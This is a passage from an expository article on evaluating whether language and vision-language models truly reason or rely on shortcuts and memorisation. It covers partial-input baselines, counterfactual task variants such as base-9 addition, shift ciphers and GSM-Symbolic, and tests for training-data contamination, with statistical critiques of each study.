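| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 45 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 32 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 66 | 44 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 49 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 78 | 38 | 49 | 31 |

The correction lowers the scores, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still keep over half of their advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro keeps much less. It scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained another 37 points with them, which contradicts Asadi and colleagues' claim that every model scored more without images than the images added. These figures may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

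In the most extreme result in *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its developers released the base model months before ReXVQA came out, so it is unlikely to have seen the test during pretraining. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written, and the radiologists had no such practice. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA doesn't measure the ability to read X-rays, but weak evidence about whether a frontier model uses an X-ray when it has one.

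The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that when a model behaves as if an image were there, it picks up cues that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. They tested only one model this way and did not examine its internals, so the explanation is uncertain. Whatever the explanation, developers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image, as they often do, will miss some of them. The developers of MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, and GPT-5.1 still got 48% right without images.

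A model can describe an image convincingly without using one. On a separate set of 200 questions with no images attached, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a licence plate number, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas.

### Swapping the image instead of removing it

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, while three other models lost between 2 and 9 points. They took this as a sign that GPT-4o relies on images the most of the four. But they also report that its score fell so far largely because it refused to answer, which counted as an error. A model that correctly notices the missing image can therefore seem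 more dependent on images than a model that makes up an answer.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found a similar problem with yes/no questions. They replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat and asked models whether a finding was present. The multimodal models that used the X-ray when they had it now either gave no answer or answered "no". Their accuracy on the questions they answered was therefore the share whose correct answer was "no", and a test with a different mix of correct answers would have given a different accuracy for the same behaviour.

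Lotfinia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on swaps, in which they kept the question but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. In a same-label swap, the new X-ray has the same correct answer, so a model that reads X-rays should keep its answer. In an opposite-label swap, the correct answer is reversed, so the model should change its answer. A model that ignores the image keeps its answer in both cases, and one that only reacts to unfamiliar pictures changes its answer about equally often in both.

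The study tested eight open systems on 2,548 questions. Two of the systems received only the text, and one, a simple classifier, received only the image. The next table shows the share of originally correct answers that changed after each swap. The last column gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" items) for the 1,976 questions that need the image. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure.

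| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7 | 59.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 57.4 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 0 | 0 | 53.0 |

(The classifier answered only some of these questions, so its accuracy is not fully comparable. The other text-only system scored 43.3%.)

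The top four systems use the image, since their answers partly follow the label of the new X-ray. They also beat the text-only MedGemma on the questions that need the image, with Gemma 4, the best multimodal model, ahead by 10.4 points. But their use of the image is far from reliable, because they kept about half of the answers that had been correct before the evidence was reversed. LLaVA-Med answers "yes" to every question, even though it receives the X-ray.

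Ordinary accuracy did not show these differences. Across all questions, the text-only MedGemma scored 55.3%, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on a subset of 452 questions where the finding was always present, ahead of Gemma 4, because it answered "yes" to nearly every question of this type. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

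A swap leaves some doubt about what in the image a model uses. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the X-rays only on the finding in the question. A model could therefore base its answer on a medical device or another disease that often accompanies the finding, much as some image classifiers have relied on hospital markers instead of signs of disease.

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced each benchmark image with a very similar one. Small open models lost at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, but 48 to 61 points on general ones. This contrast may exaggerate the problem. In the retrieval method they describe, the new image comes from an item with a different recorded answer, but that item can also have a different question, so the new image may still support the old answer. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this by matching on the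 finding that the question asks about.

### Centaur without the experiment

Partial-input tests are also central to a dispute in psychology. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 experiments. It predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models that psychologists use for individual experiments. Its developers argued that one model may capture many aspects of human cognition.

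In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had best predicted people's choices. They removed or replaced parts of the model's input and measured how much probability it assigned to the choices people had made.

| What Centaur received | Tasks where it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| Record of each trial, no instructions | 4 of 4 |
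| Record of each trial, with an instruction to always output "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Only the participant's earlier choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. An earlier critique by Xie and Zhu (2025), *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, supports this conclusion. They too found that Centaur beat the specialised models without a description of the task, but it did worse than them in some tasks when given the description but no record of earlier choices. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which reconstructs both sets of tests, Centaur had to predict each trial in isolation in this condition.

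The three rows of the table differ in how strong their evidence is. A model can sometimes work out the task from the record of a trial. In one experiment, the record describes a tree and states that the participant rejected it and that planting it would have earned 50 points. A model that infers the aim from this is not using a shortcut. The instruction to output "J" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict people, and the record shows a person who did not always press J. The condition with only earlier choices provides the strongest evidence, because a model cannot infer the task from a string of letters. Even there, a model can legitimately use people's habits to predict their choices, since habits are part of their behaviour. This becomes a shortcut when someone presents the score as evidence that the model captures how people think about the task.

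Centaur also predicted people significantly better with its full input than in any of the altered conditions, so it does use the context. Its developers had not responded to questions about the critique when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. In that article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, says that four tasks do not refute the research programme, but that Liu and Ding have done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

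### From a solvable benchmark to a model's shortcut

When a model can answer without the premise or the image, the benchmark permits a shortcut, but a model with the full input doesn't necessarily use it. Suppose a text-only model gets 54% on a visual benchmark and a model that also receives the images gets 63%. The second model may rely on the text for most items and use the image only occasionally. It may also use the image on every item and reach the same answer as the text-only model on many of them because both are right.

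In *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a language inference model could override the answer that the hypothesis suggests by itself. They built 600 examples with edited premises. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, responded to the edits even though the hypotheses in its training data were full of cues to the answer. A high hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the premise when it is given both sentences. The failures on HANS, however, show that a model can use the premise badly.

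To show that a model with full input uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue and leave the rest of the input alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical questions with images in *MedQA-MM*. Across six datasets, open models averaged 63% with the full input, 54% without the image, and 30% with only the answer options. In many questions the correct option was noticeably longer than the others. Wang and colleagues edited 306 of these questions to remove the difference in length, and kept the image, the question and the correct answer. Accuracy with the full input fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the edited wrong options more often and the untouched wrong options less often, as expected if they had been using length. An edit can also make a wrong option more plausible in other ways, so length may not account for the whole drop.

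### When the baseline fails

A low partial-input score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the baseline may be too weak to find the cues. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore propose training the baseline on the benchmark itself. They split the test questions into several parts, fine-tune a language model on the text of all parts but one, and test it on the part left out, repeating this until each part has been left out once. The model never trains on a question it is tested on, so a high score means the questions share patterns that a model can learn without images. Brown and colleagues found such patterns in all four benchmarks they examined and used the results to filter out the most affected questions.

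Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only 23% to 26% of each benchmark. Some of the removed questions were probably fine, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions. The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because the same three models had got all of them wrong without the image. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15% with images, which is lower than guessing would score. Asadi and colleagues accept that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

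Partial-input baselines cannot detect cues that appear only when the parts of the input are combined. For example, an NLI dataset could end every sentence with either a full stop or an exclamation mark, and use the label *entailment* exactly when the two sentences end the same way. If both marks are equally common under every label, neither sentence's punctuation helps predict the label by itself, but a model that sees both sentences can get a perfect score from the punctuation alone. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with hidden patterns of this kind, then looked for real examples in SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only model some trivial patterns from the premise, it solved 15% of the items that earlier work had classed as hard because hypothesis-only models failed on them. The lexical overlap heuristic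 also depends on both sentences, so a baseline that sees only one of them could not have found it.

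## Changed versions of tasks that large language models solve

A model that has a general solution to a task should do about as well when the task changes but the required procedure stays the same. To test this, researchers change the conventions, numbers or wording of a task that a model already solves, and compare the scores. They don't need to suspect a particular heuristic beforehand, as they would to build a test like HANS, and the model still gets all the information it needs, unlike in a partial-input test. A drop in score suggests that the model relied on something specific to the familiar version, but the new version may simply be harder.

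Most of the best-known studies of this kind tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how models perform in 2026. The study designs still apply to newer models, as do the disputes over what a drop in scores means.

### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input $x$ into an output under a set of conditions $w$. An ordinary test uses new inputs but keeps the usual conditions. Wu and colleagues instead changed the conditions of 11 tasks, the simplest of which was adding two-digit numbers, and called the results counterfactual tasks.

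In base 10, a column carries when it reaches ten, so 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column of the same sum adds up to twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so the answer is 63. Someone who understands carrying has to change only one number in the procedure.

A model could also fail because it doesn't understand the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check. For addition, the check was to give the next number in the given base (in base 9, 20 follows 18). The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. In both addition rows, the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

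| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 98 | 90 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Addition, no examples | 60 | 39 | 98 | 57 | 74 |
| Addition, 16 worked examples | 100 | 88 | 100 | 87 | 89 |

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 did worst in bases 9 and 11, the two closest to base 10. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, even though base 16 needs six more digits than base 10. These results fit an explanation based on how familiar each base is better than one based on how difficult it is.

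Sixteen examples closed most of the gap, so the low scores partly reflect GPT-4's default behaviour rather than its ability. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained and doubt that more examples would close it, because the gains were levelling off. An early version of Claude fell from 99% in base 10 to 1% in base 9, but this is weaker evidence than GPT-4's smaller drop because Claude also failed more than half of the comprehension check in base 9.

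GPT-4 also did worse on changed versions of other tasks. It correctly predicted the output of 74% of programs in ordinary Python, but 25% when the prompt described a version that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy on logic problems fell from 99% to 83% when the premises contradicted common sense. It still did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recall can coexist in one model.

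### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Moving every letter back by the same number of places decodes the message. The procedure is the same for all 25 shifts, but some shifts are much more common in web text. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and explanations of the cipher often use a shift of 1.

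In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They had it decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift, telling it which shift to use and giving it an example. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because a shift of 13 takes more counting than a shift of 2.

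Decoding a shift of 1 twice also decodes a shift of 2. If GPT-4's method worked equally well on any text, both steps would succeed about 67% of the time ($0.82^2$). But the correct output of the first step is gibberish, and GPT-4 is much worse at producing improbable text. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?".

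McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

For a cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for all others, which makes the second factor, how common the sentence is, irrelevant. A trained network only approximates these values. Suppose it gives the correct sentence 0.9 and a wrong one 0.01, but the wrong one is a thousand times more common in English. Multiplying the two factors then gives the wrong sentence a relative score of 10, against 0.9 for the correct one. GPT-4 often makes errors that fit this pattern. When given a message encoded with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

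GPT-4 also did much better on the common version of other tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Alphabetical order comes up in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order come up about equally often. In a control task that used numbers, GPT-4 sorted with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so the difficulty did not come from reversing an order.

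In late 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early reasoning model (a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers). McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The gap in accuracy between common and rare versions of the tasks nearly disappeared. On acronyms, for example, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

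Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with the letter *i*, o1 again did better at alphabetical than at reverse order. A gap also returned for ciphers when the hidden sentences were improbable. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. For acronyms and ciphers, o1 also wrote far more intermediate tokens on the rare version, even where it was equally accurate. The new training had therefore given o1 procedures that transferred to rare versions, but o1 carried them out less reliably when the result was unlikely text.

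### New names and numbers in school maths problems

GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them. They also made some versions with extra clauses that add steps to the solution, and others with an extra clause that does not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last three columns are averages over the 50 sets.

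| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new sets. They suggest that some models had seen the originals in training. However, in their full results, five models have exactly the same average and spread on the new sets as their instruction-tuned versions. This is probably a copying error, so the count of 21 is uncertain.

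Changing only the names affected the models less than changing the numbers. Another change is to put a problem's statements in a different order. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which models did arithmetic without writing out the steps. The models often treated operations such as subtraction as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. This worked when the problems followed a fixed template, but accuracy fell sharply when the statements came in random order.

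### How to read a drop in score

Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 original problems and 88 of 100 changed ones. If the two sets were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100}} \approx 0.039.$$

The drop of 0.07 is then about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

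But the sets are not independent, because every changed problem has an original. Problems that the model solves in both versions, or in neither, contribute nothing to the drop. Let $b$ be the number it solves only in the original version and $c$ the number it solves only in the changed version. Here $b - c = 7$. If the change made no difference, each of these problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the drop in standard errors is

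$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

The model failed five of the original tasks, so $c$ can be any whole number from 0 to 5. The evidence can therefore differ considerably even when the two scores are the same.

| Solved only in original ($b$) | Solved only in changed version ($c$) | $z$ | Exact probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.6% |
| 9 | 2 | 2.1 | 6.5% |
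| 12 | 5 | 1.7 | 14% |

A reader can't tell from the two scores alone which row applies, so researchers should publish the results for each item. Pairing each problem with its changed version removes the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others, but not the noise from the particular numbers in the new version. Removing that requires several versions of each problem, as in GSM-Symbolic.

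Researchers disagree about how to compare the scores on those 50 versions with the original score. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average over the 50 sets differs from the score on the original questions, and treated the original score as exact. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was 79.1, with a standard deviation of 3.0 between sets. The standard error of that average is 3.0 divided by $\sqrt{50}$, or 0.42, so the original score of 87 is nearly 19 standard errors away. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original questions are also a sample, and proposed a two-sample test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant on that test. They reply that it doesn't take into account whether the model solved the original question, and that a model which understands a question should also solve it with the names changed.

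Another option is to treat the original questions as one more set from the same templates, which keeps the pairing by template without treating the original score as exact. Gemma's score of 87 is then 2.6 standard deviations above its average, o1-preview's 96 is 1.8 above, and GPT-4o's 95 is almost exactly average. The evidence for an advantage on the original questions is therefore fairly good for Gemma, weak for o1-preview and absent for GPT-4o.

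Even a real advantage on GSM8K may not necessarily come from memorised questions, because the numbers in the new sets are slightly larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new sets. They consider this difference too small to matter, but errors add up over a solution. With four equations per problem, all four would be correct 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new sets. This 2.3-point difference is more than a quarter of Gemma's drop. Newly written questions, such as those in GSM1k, test for memorisation more directly.

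### An irrelevant clause

Adding an irrelevant clause lowers accuracy by too much for these statistical doubts to matter. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double the number he picked on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

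Adding two clauses that o1-preview needed to use left its score almost unchanged, while adding one clause that it needed to ignore lowered the score by 15 points. This suggests that length doesn't explain the drop, even though longer problems are usually harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave some models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, but most of these models' scores hardly changed.

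They conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that school problems rarely include useless information, so a detail is normally there to be used. Some of the added clauses are also less clearly irrelevant than others. In one problem, the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A reader could reasonably take this to mean that the donated items don't count, as o1-preview did. But o1-preview was plainly wrong to take 10% off in another problem, where prices were 10% lower last year and the question is what a customer should pay now.

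A similar fault was still present in July 2026, when the models in the car-wash study often applied constraints that were absent.

### Changes that break the method

A model may learn a method that works with any numbers, but still apply it to similar-looking problems that need a different one. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models for this, using 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark based on US high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each problem, with as few edits as possible. The original method still works for one variant but not for the other.

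| Model | Original | Same method works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Most models did almost as well on variants where the original method still worked. GPT-4o's drop of 5 points is only about 1.2 standard errors if the sets are treated as independent. The exception was MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, which fell from 32% to 7% on problems from MATH's published training set. On problems from the test set, it scored 5% on the originals and 8% on the variants. This is strong evidence of memorisation, because MetaMath's score dropped only on problems it could have trained on.

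All 18 models did much worse when the original solution method no longer worked. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. The answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the variant, the three speak in a set order, and the first and third must both sit next to the second. The second speaker can be any of the ten, with two ways to place the others, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of its 20 attempts. In about a third of its errors, it reduced the new condition to the old one and followed the old solution.

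Such errors show that the original method interfered, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how often this happens. Huang and colleagues designed these variants to need harder skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the changes make the problems more complex. To separate interference from difficulty, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude's. With so few cases, the 95% interval around the 40% is about 22% to 61%.

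Placing the original problem and its solution in the prompt made such errors more common on the variants where the original method no longer works. This increase is better evidence of interference than the drop in accuracy, because the variant is equally hard with or without the original in the prompt.

### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Some changed tasks need the same procedure but more steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles whose rules stay the same while the number of pieces grows. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that don't write out long chains of steps, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did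 as well or better with fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both types fell to zero. They interpreted this collapse as a sign of a fundamental limitation.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the original paper's scoring counted output length limits and unsolvable puzzles as failures of reasoning. The comment's human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

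The length of the answers is a serious problem. A tower of $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and over a million for 20. Even well within the length limit, rare errors add up. If a model knows the procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes the puzzle without an error in 88% of attempts with 7 disks, 36% with 10, and 2% with 12. A fall to zero is therefore expected even if a model uses the right procedure throughout. To show that the models did use it, researchers would need to check whether the error rate per move stays constant as the puzzle grows.

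Changing the numbers in a river-crossing puzzle can easily make it unsolvable. In the classic version with jealous couples, a boat that holds three people can take five couples across but not six, so a score of zero on the six-couple puzzle is no evidence about the model's ability.

A model that can run code doesn't have to write out the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, because a program of a few lines solves the puzzle for any number of disks. But that program is a standard textbook example, so a model that writes it may only be recalling it. Success with tools shows that the model can solve the puzzle, but not whether it could work out the procedure for an unfamiliar one. Huang and colleagues banned code from their own test because a simple search program would have solved many of the problems.

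The objections show that a score of zero does not establish a fundamental limit on reasoning. They weaken the comparison on small and medium-sized puzzles much less, because the answers are short and both types of model faced the same puzzles and scoring. Shojaee and colleagues also showed that these models could not reliably write out a long solution without help, which limits their use for that purpose whatever the cause.

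### Whether people do worse too

People also find unfamiliar versions harder. Most adults would add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, and many musicians transpose a melody by recalling it in its usual key first, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under time pressure, but expect them to manage with enough time to think and revise. Mirzadeh and colleagues assume that new names would barely affect a pupil who understands a problem, but they did not test any pupils.

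Crowd workers also scored lower on HANS than on ordinary language inference, but their errors, unlike the models', did not follow the heuristics.

The kind of error is therefore more informative than the size of the drop. Someone who understands base 9 but adds carelessly will make various mistakes, while someone who ignores the base will keep giving the base-10 answer. Researchers can compare each wrong answer with the correct answer to the familiar version, such as the 1/12 in the seating problem. Right answers need checking too, because a model can reach them by an unintended rule, as researchers found with the grid puzzles of ConceptARC.

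## Tracing correct answers to the training data

A drop in score on changed problems can suggest that a model had seen the originals, but confirming this takes evidence about the training data. The usual check searches that data for long runs of words that also occur in the test items, but it misses paraphrases. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which rephrased test items escaped such searches and still affected scores. Many developers also keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer its contents from what the model can do.

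### Text that a model can reproduce

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a passage of training text extractable if the model outputs it word for word when given the text that precedes it. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

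"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from its public training data. Each model was prompted with the start of a passage and had to reproduce the last 50 tokens. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed correctly by 19 percentage points. The share also grew with the number of copies of a passage in the training data and with the length of the prompt. The largest model correctly completed 33% of the passages with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt.

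A model could also complete a passage correctly because it predicts text well, without having memorised the passage. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. It correctly completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of GPT-Neo's correct completions therefore came from memorisation.

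These percentages are high because the sample deliberately included many passages with hundreds of copies. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of the whole training set. A longer prompt might have extracted more. The test also requires an exact match, so it doesn't detect passages that the model can only paraphrase.

### How much a model can store

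Morris and colleagues measured how much small transformers can store by training them on random sequences of tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

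At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues cite could store about 29 billion bits. That is 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, enough for only a very small part of the text. This is a long extrapolation, however, because the capacities they list are for models with fewer than 7 million parameters. Estimates of capacity per parameter also vary between studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with another family of small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits for synthetic facts.

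A model could plausibly have memorised a benchmark under any of these estimates. If each problem and its solution take 2,000 bits to store, 500 problems take a million bits, which is less than 0.02% of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity even at 0.8 bits per parameter. Popular benchmarks are also copied across many web pages, and models memorise repeated text the most.

### Finishing a question from its first part

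Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a benchmark, without access to its training data, by giving it the first part of each question and checking whether it produces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this test on several sets of mathematics problems to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

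| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could hardly have worked out so many answers from incomplete questions. It probably wasn't just good at guessing how questions end, because it failed on the newest benchmarks. Together these results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500. The zero scores are weaker evidence of clean data, because a model trained on paraphrases of the questions, but not the originals, would also fail to complete the original wording.

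### Random rewards

This contamination affected a surprising claim about reinforcement learning. In the usual method for mathematics, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when rewards were assigned at random.

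Wu and colleagues reproduced the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not in Llama. Much of Qwen's improvement came from the prompt format. Qwen did worse when questions were in the standard chat format, and the training largely brought it back to the level it had already reached without that format.

They then trained Qwen on 700 randomly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have seen before. With correct rewards, it eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it did not improve reliably, and with inverted rewards its performance collapsed.

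Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training algorithm's limit on how far a token's probability can move from its old value in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it back equally from both sides. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already strongly prefers, including memorised answers.

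However, a model can also strongly prefer an answer because it knows how to solve the problem, and the same mechanism would strengthen that answer too. Besides being new, the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in requiring long decimal calculations and in its reward, which Wu and colleagues changed from all-or-nothing to partial credit for close answers. They have shown that MATH-500 is a poor benchmark for Qwen and that random rewards don't help it on at least one clean task, but their evidence that memorised answers caused the improvement is weaker. A stronger test would use newly written competition problems with the original reward.

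### Newly written questions

Comparing a model's scores on an old test and a new one of the same kind can also reveal the effect of paraphrased copies, because the comparison captures any advantage on the old items, whatever wording the model saw. The two tests must be equally hard, though. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took particular care to match difficulty in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, written by people without help from language models.

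People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another group, given 15 minutes for each set, solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues also matched the size of the answers in the two sets, whereas a difference in answer size complicates the results of GSM-Symbolic.

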